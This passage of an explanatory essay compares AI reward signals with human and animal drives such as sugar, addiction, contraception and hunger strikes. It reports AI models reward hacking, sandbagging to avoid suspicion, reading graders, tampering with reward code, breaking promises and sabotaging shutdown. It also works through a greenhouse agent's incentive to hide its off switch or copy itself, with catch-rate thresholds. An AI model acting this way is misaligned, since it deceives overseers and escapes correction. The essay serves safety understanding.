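A simpler version could use Yoshida and Man's possessors. After training, researchers would reduce the weight on the partner's need from 0.5 to zero. The possessor would keep feeding its partner while learning was switched off, because the weight affects only the reward. If researchers switched learning on, they could measure how soon the possessor stopped feeding its partner and whether it also stopped carrying food towards it. This would show how quickly learned helping fades once its reward is gone,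 but not whether the agent can foresee the change.

The valley experiment wouldn't need a frontier model. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* used an agent with about five million parameters, trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a game based on Crafter. The researchers chose Craftax partly because it might encourage long-term reasoning that they could redirect towards new goals. Their agent was rewarded for achievements, so an equivalent test of binding would instead base rewards on bodily needs.

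Researchers could run a similar test on a small language model. They could train it on fictional medical records that include each patient's pain and mobility, with a fixed score that favours low pain. They would then change the score to favour mobility and retrain the model on advice about a few treatments. If its concept of a good treatment depends on the score, its advice should also change for treatments left out of the retraining, including some for which it was given only descriptions.

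## What goes wrong when a capable learner is tied to a fixed signal?

An agent that lost interest in the coat, the key and the coins as soon as its set point changed would be tightly bound to its reference signal. It could still do things its designers would hate, because the signal only stands in for what they want. The same problem arose in human evolution, since people are capable learners with drives they didn't choose. Human behaviour is therefore the longest record of how well fixed drives control a capable learner.

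### Sweets and drugs

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a signal in a way that defeats its purpose. Chen and Macosko give refined sugar as an example. People have an innate drive to eat calorie-rich food, which served them well when such food was scarce. A can of cola satisfies the drive but provides little else the body needs.

Sugar is only part of the problem. Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a research ward and eat as much as they liked of ultra-processed meals for two weeks and minimally processed meals for another two. Both menus offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre. On the ultra-processed menu, people ate about 500 more calories a day and gained almost a kilogram. Their bodies' regulation of food intake failed within days, even though they had nothing to gain from overeating.

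Addictive drugs interfere with learning more directly, because many of them raise dopamine chemically. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish modelled this with a small change to the standard theory. Normally the brain raises its estimate of a reward until the estimate is right and the prediction error is zero. Redish assumed that a drug adds a surge of dopamine that no expectation can cancel. Suppose food and a drug both have a reward of 10, the learning rate is 0.5, and the drug adds 4 to the error and never lets it fall below 4:

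| Experience | Learned value of food | Learned value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 7 |
| 2nd | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 3rd | 8.75 | 12.5 |
| 4th | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| 5th | 9.7 | 16.5 |

The value of food levels off just below 10, while the value of the drug keeps rising by 2 each time.

Animals normally learn little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the reward, because there is no prediction error left to learn from. The model predicts that a drug always leaves some error, so the new cue should gain value anyway. This turned out to be wrong when Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested it in 2007 with rats and cocaine. The old cue still blocked learning about the new one. Learned predictions can apparently offset at least part of the drug's surge, though drugs can clearly become far more attractive than their benefits justify.

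### Contraception

People who use contraception satisfy the sex drive, one of the strongest drives evolution produced, while avoiding the reproduction that made it useful to their genes. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from about five in the 1960s to a little over two in 2024. Contraception is one of the causes, along with lower child mortality and better education for girls.

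Someone who drinks too much cola may be fooled by the taste, but couples who use contraception know what they are doing. They can separate sex from pregnancy because they have a good model of how one leads to the other. A chimpanzee couldn't do this. People have understood the evolutionary purpose of sex since Darwin, yet hardly anyone has felt obliged to have more children because of it. This is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that a more capable learner will understand what its signal was for and act accordingly.

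Nothing has gone wrong for the couple, but AI designers are in evolution's position. Their one consolation is that people also evolved a fondness for children, which is closer to the goal of reproduction than sexual desire is, and many people who could avoid having children choose to have some.

### Refusing food

In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland, after 46 to 73 days without food. They wanted political prisoner status and a united Ireland. Genes don't specify either goal, so a learned goal had overridden hunger, one of the oldest drives.

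Kulveit said that plans that violate the fixed priors rarely come up. Hunger strikes are rare, but the prisoners considered such a plan for weeks and carried it out. The hypothesis could still hold if other drives were stronger. The prisoners were loyal to each other and cared what their community thought of them, and Byrnes would trace both to innate social instincts. Hunger strikers also commonly report that the feeling of hunger fades after a few days, so the signal may have been weaker than it seems from outside. Either way, a designer can't assume that a drive will determine behavior just because it is innate and serves survival.

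Anorexia looks like an even clearer case, since people with the illness keep restricting food for years while their hormones signal starvation, typically with high ghrelin and low leptin. Two findings suggest that the usual explanation, that learned ideas about weight override hunger, is incomplete. Rats have no ideas about being thin, yet when they have a running wheel and can eat for only an hour or so a day, they often run more and more and eat too little, and some die unless researchers intervene. And when Watson, Yilmaz and colleagues (2019) compared the genes of about 17,000 people with anorexia with those of people without it, they found genetic links to metabolism as well as to psychiatric disorders. In some patients the regulating circuits may be working differently, which would make anorexia partly a fault in the signal.

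### What GLP-1 drugs do to craving

Doctors can also change a bodily signal on purpose with drugs such as semaglutide. These drugs mimic GLP-1, an appetite-reducing hormone that the gut releases after a meal.

If learned wants depend on bodily signals, drugs such as semaglutide should change what people want as well as how full they feel. Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people with obesity semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. On semaglutide they ate about a quarter less than on the placebo, had fewer cravings and liked fatty food less, without having to be taught that it was bad for them.

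The effect extends to alcohol. Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on the drug drank less in a laboratory session and reported less craving for alcohol, though they didn't drink on fewer days. The desire for alcohol is largely learned, yet changing a gut hormone's signal weakened it.

The drugs also show that the change needn't be permanent. When participants in a large trial stopped taking semaglutide, they regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year. We would expect this if the drug had weakened old wants without erasing them, much as the salt lever lost its attraction once the rats had recovered.

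However, GLP-1 drugs also act outside the innate circuits. Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry the GLP-1 receptor, but so do cells in the learning subsystem. The drugs seem to act on the striatum to affect craving, and on the hippocampus to affect the pull of familiar places and cues. They can also cause nausea, which by itself puts people off drinking. So the trials are good evidence that adults' learned wants still depend on chemical signals, but weaker evidence that this dependence works through the innate circuits.

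### Gaming the signal

The best-known AI example is a boat-racing game. The agent got points for collecting power-ups, and it learned to drive in circles collecting them because this scored more than finishing the race.

A capable learner is more likely to find such tricks because it considers more options. Suppose a health assistant gets its reward from a user's fitness watch, and one plan in 10,000 fools the watch, for instance by strapping it to the dog, and scores better than any plan that doesn't. An assistant that considers ten plans will find one of these about 0.1% of the time. With the same reward, an assistant that considers 100,000 plans will almost always find one and choose it, because it scores best.

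Designers can fix a learner's tricks as long as they recognise them, as the boat's designers could when they saw it going in circles, but some recent models have hidden theirs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The paper also cites the evaluation group METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its draft submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup.

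### Tampering with the source

An agent could also leave the watch alone and change the number it produces. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post about how training shapes a model's goals, described what a very powerful health assistant might do if its reward depended on heart rate, sleep and steps. If it gamed the signal, it might force the user to exercise forever and stop anyone from switching it off. If it tampered with the reward itself, it would set the reward to the highest possible value, regardless of the user's heart rate, and defend the computer that stored it.

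Rats do something similar. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let them press a lever to receive a brief current, and some pressed it thousands of times an hour. In a 1965 experiment, rats that had an hour a day to eat or to stimulate themselves sometimes chose the current and starved.

Alex Turner made the main argument against expecting this from AI systems in another 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it, so an agent rewarded for helping people learns to help people, but doesn't automatically learn to want reward. Most people have heard that heroin feels wonderful and still don't try it, because they can see it would get in the way of other things they want. The mice that wouldn't press a lever to silence their own hunger neurons also fit Turner's view.

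But the rats with electrodes had already felt the current, and an AI system in training may also discover tampering by accident. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) tested how this could start. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward by flattering users or by altering a checklist to look complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never seen in training. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts. A comparable model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts. The tampering was rare, but the model had generalised to it from milder forms of cheating.

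### What happened to o3 during training

Whether Turner's reply holds for a given AI system depends on the goals it learned in training. These are hard to observe, because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave the same way whenever helping earns a high score.

In a December post in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A *reward-hacking* model does something unintended that scores well, while a *reward-seeking* model reasons about what would score well and acts on that reasoning. The boat was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, since it had no concept of reward. A model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers faking a test result, decides that the grader would notice, and does the work honestly instead.

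Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, found a way to tell a helpful model from a reward-seeking one. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the program that scores its answers in training, and checked whether its behaviour changed too. To do this they trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents the grader liked one style of code and users liked another, and in the other copy's documents the preferences were the other way round. The measure is simple:

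gap = how often a copy uses a style when the grader likes it − how often when the other party likes it

If the model always follows the grader, the gap is 100 percentage points. If it always follows the users, the gap is −100.

The documents had to give the two parties opposite preferences because models infer one party's preferences from the other's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

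The team applied the method to *checkpoints* (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become better at acting on documents.

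They then tried something more serious than style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds it can't finish the job without it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed this. The model broke its promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
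|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate in the table. Its reasoning sometimes included an explicit decision to do so. In one example, the reasoning mentioned that the leadership treats broken commitments as serious failures, then turned to how its answers are usually graded, and ended with a decision to make the promise and break it.

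The late checkpoint's behaviour followed the signal closely, as a designer who wants a model bound to a signal would hope. But it tracked the grader's approval instead of the honesty or good work the grader was supposed to represent, as if the mice had learned to press the lever for relief and lost interest in food.

This evidence is limited because the checkpoints were never released to the public and the trend was weaker on two of the four main coding tests. The team also checked the method on models it had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but it failed on three of four tests for a model trained to please users. Training on reward hacking raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

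The effect may also depend on the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo 3 is a much smaller project than o3 and probably had far less reinforcement learning, so both results may be right.

### Why varied training might make this worse

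The usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is more varied training. An agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always there will stop doing so once the coin's position varies during training.

This may not work for reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to explain why. In each training environment, the learner can either use a trick that works only there or reason about what the grader will reward. It gets better at whichever method it uses, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. Reasoning about the grader may be clumsy at first, but it is useful in every environment, so practice in any of them helps in all the others. In the simulations, reward-seeking became dominant even when it was very rare at first, as long as there were enough different environments. The rarer it was, the more environments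 it needed.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that getting better at a trick specific to one environment doesn't help a learner that is thinking about the grader. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments, and nobody would call that reward-seeking. Varied training should favour every general skill, including the ones designers want.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, makes this kind of argument measurable. It describes mathematically why some of a model's traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and tests that description on several training setups. The team wants to identify which training pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a single goal that applies everywhere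 is also simple, which could help it survive training. By the same reasoning, a model that sought reward only to protect a secret long-term goal would be more complicated, and might lose the extra reasoning if training never used it.

A reward-seeking model isn't necessarily dangerous while somebody is grading it. It may even try to infer what a good grader would want when there isn't one. But Højmark and colleagues warn that nothing fixed guides its behaviour when nobody is checking, and that it has a reason to take control of the grading if it can. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also says such motives could lead to people losing control, though it calls its analysis speculative.

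### When the concept changes

The signal can also stay the same while the learner's concepts change. Suppose a care robot's reward depends on its learned concept of a comfortable patient. As the robot learns more, that concept splits into "looks relaxed" and "is free of pain". Nearly all its patients so far have been both or neither, so its experience doesn't settle which of the two the reward was for.

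Under the learning rule from the wasp example, if both new concepts are active for a comfortable patient and both weights start at 0, each weight rises to 0.5 and the total is 1, which is correct. Then a patient arrives who is heavily sedated but in pain. She looks relaxed, so the robot predicts a comfort of 0.5 when the correct value is 0. If a nurse discovers the pain and the robot gets a reading of 0, the weight on "looks relaxed" drops to 0.25. A second such case would lower it to 0.125. Without the nurse's reading, the weight stays at 0.5, and the robot has a lasting incentive to sedate people who are hard to make comfortable.

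So the binding stays accurate only if an independent signal keeps arriving in cases where one concept applies and the other doesn't. Those cases are rare in ordinary life, but a capable robot can produce any number of them. The chicks that followed coloured boxes made a cruder version of the mistake, because for their ancestors, the first thing a chick saw had always been its mother.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered an agent that replaces its whole picture of the world with a better one. If its goal refers to something missing from the new picture, the agent needs to translate the goal, and there may be several ways to do that.

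One reply is that people's drives survive such changes. Children who learn that water is made of molecules still get thirsty, because thirst depends on the state of the blood, which is the same under any theory of water. Parents who read that love involves hormones still love their children. This reply works best for drives that have their own sensor. Nobody has a sensor for whether a stranger is being treated fairly, and people's views on which strangers are worth caring about have changed enormously over the centuries.

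Another reply is that some concepts get clearer as a learner improves. Højmark and colleagues expect this of the concepts of user, developer and grader, because representing them is useful to any capable model. A clearer concept of the user would help designers who want a model to serve users, but the model could also use its clearer concept of the grader to please the grader instead.

### A modest target and an off switch

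Designers might hope to avoid the worst outcomes by giving an agent a modest aim. Suppose its only goal is to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees for 100 days. It doesn't want a bigger greenhouse or a second one. On any day there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off, after which the greenhouse cools and the agent has failed. Its chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The agent could reduce the daily risk by hiding the switch or copying itself to another computer:

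| Daily risk of shutdown | Chance of lasting 100 days |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

This step would probably help the greenhouse more than anything else the agent could do. To take it, the agent only has to work out that the heating stops when the agent stops. It doesn't have to fear death or want power. The step also makes the owners ten times less likely to stop the agent on a given day.

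Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In tests that Palisade Research reported in 2025, o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown.

Good supervision can remove the incentive to disable the switch. If the owners catch 60% of attempts and turn the agent off at once, its chance of success after trying is 0.4 × 0.90, or 36%, slightly worse than if it leaves the switch alone. If they catch fewer than about 60%, the agent does better by trying. But supervision has to be this good against every method the agent can think of, and a more capable agent will think of more methods that people don't catch.

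The incentive to resist shutdown also depends on how the designer counts the days after it. The greenhouse agent counts them as failures. Keramati and Gutkin define reward as a reduction in the distance from the set point, and a designer using that definition could let rewards stop at shutdown. An agent already at its set point can't get any closer to it, so its total future reward is at most zero. Shutdown gives it exactly zero, so it has no reason to resist. A hungry agent could still gain reward by eating, so it has a reason to resist, at least until it has eaten.

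That solution fails when the agent expects things to get worse. If it can't find food and its future rewards add up to −3, being switched off is an improvement. The simulated agents that caused their own deaths in a maze apparently learned this. A designer would have to balance the two cases exactly by giving the agent a reward at shutdown equal to what it would otherwise have received. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined this idea in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found that an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch also has no reason to keep the switch working.

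### Many opposing drives

Designers could copy the brain by giving an AI system many drives that check one another. A plan that satisfies one drive by trickery will usually conflict with another, as when someone who eats mostly sweets starts to feel sick.

Suppose an AI system has five signals, and a given bad plan has a 10% chance of fooling each one. If the signals fail independently, a bad plan fools all five only once in 100,000 times, but a planner that searches through a million bad plans will still find about ten that do. The signals may also not fail independently. If all five rely on the same camera, one well-placed photograph could fool them together, and the chance goes back to 10%.

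Addiction also shows what can happen when one signal becomes much stronger than the rest. Chen and Macosko describe patients who give up activities they enjoyed and tolerate social isolation to keep taking a drug. Their other drives still exist but are outweighed. Designers could limit how much any one signal counts, which evolution evidently didn't do for dopamine.

The drives also have to be the right ones. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes says programmers could install drives unlike any animal's, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance, and he expects them to do so by default. He also lists a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but says nobody knows how to build it.

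### Bounded targets

A target of ten units of food gives an agent no reason to collect a thousand, which rules out some of the most extreme behaviour. Language models have trouble keeping to such a target when it exists only in their instructions, but a designer can build the limit into the reward.

The limit doesn't make the signal more accurate. A robot that needs its patient's comfort score to reach 8 can use sedatives to get there as easily as one built to maximize the score. The greenhouse agent also still has a reason to avoid being switched off, because an agent that is 99% sure of success can still try to be 99.9% sure. Designers could tell it to stop at 95%, which helps, but the greenhouse agent would still have to cut the daily risk from 1% to about 0.05% to get there.

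### Signals the learner can't reach

Designers can keep the program that calculates the reward on a separate computer with no connection to the agent. Some training setups have isolated the program far less carefully. Højmark and colleagues found that checkpoints of o3 searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts on the tests most likely to provoke this behavior. One checkpoint found a file that checked for a particular pattern in the code, then added that pattern to its answer even though the pattern had nothing to do with the task.

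Hiding the file would have prevented that, but it wouldn't stop an agent from changing what the grader sees, because the grader still needs information about the world. The robot that sedates its patient, for example, never touches its reward code. A locked signal mainly protects against tampering. It also makes mistakes in the signal harder to exploit, but it doesn't make them rarer.

### Signals that designers revise

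Evolution revises drives too slowly to keep up with rapid changes in the environment. Caribou time their migration by day length, but the growth of the plants they eat depends on temperature. As the climate warms, the plants come up earlier and the caribou arrive late. The designers of an AI system could correct a mismatch like this in weeks.

Revising the signal seems to help in practice. In 2026 OpenAI added a small share of examples that rewarded beneficial traits to an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture, and found that the model's alignment also improved in situations those examples didn't cover. This is encouraging because designers can't write an example for every situation.

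It is hard to tell what a revision has changed. Højmark and colleagues point out that training a reward-seeking model against bad behaviour may teach it only that this grader penalises that behaviour in this situation. The late o3 checkpoint went from breaking 87% of its promises to breaking 9% when its beliefs about the grader changed. A company that saw only the 9% figure might conclude that its model had become honest.

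An agent may also resist being revised. If the greenhouse agent learns that its owners plan to set its target to 15 degrees next week, the change is almost as bad, judged by its current target, as being switched off. Revision is therefore most useful early in training, before the agent can foresee and resist it, but that is also when designers know least about what will go wrong. Each revision also gives a reward-seeking model another reason to keep track of what the grader currently rewards.

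### Do human drives last because people can't edit them?

For most of history, nobody could change their own hypothalamus. Alcohol and opium gave people a crude way to interfere with its effects, and both have been among the most troublesome things for human societies. Hunger, pain and affection for children may well have persisted partly because people can't alter them directly.

One medical case shows what direct access to the signal can do. In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The current was also pleasurable, and she spent whole days stimulating herself, neglecting her family and her health. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she asked her family to keep the device from her, but soon demanded it back.

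Most people with partial access do better than that. In 1994 Anthony, Warner and Kessler estimated from a large American survey that about 23% of people who had tried heroin, and about 17% of those who had tried cocaine, had become dependent on it at some point. But heroin is illegal, expensive and known to kill people, all of which discourage a second dose. A safe, free device with the same effect would be much harder to resist.

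People also edit their drives for good reasons. Someone who takes semaglutide usually wants to want less food. They judge their appetite by their other values, such as wanting to live to see their grandchildren. Few parents would take a pill that made them stop loving their children, however happy it made them, because they would judge the pill with the love they have now. Access to one's own drives may therefore be fairly safe for someone whose other values are sound and who has time to think before acting, though it was not safe for the woman with the dial.

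An AI system could end up with much better access than either of them. If it helps write its own training code, it can read its reward function, predict what a change would do and make the change in a few minutes. A system with good values would have a reason to leave those values alone, just like the parents, but a system with slightly wrong values would have the same reason and would therefore protect the mistake too.
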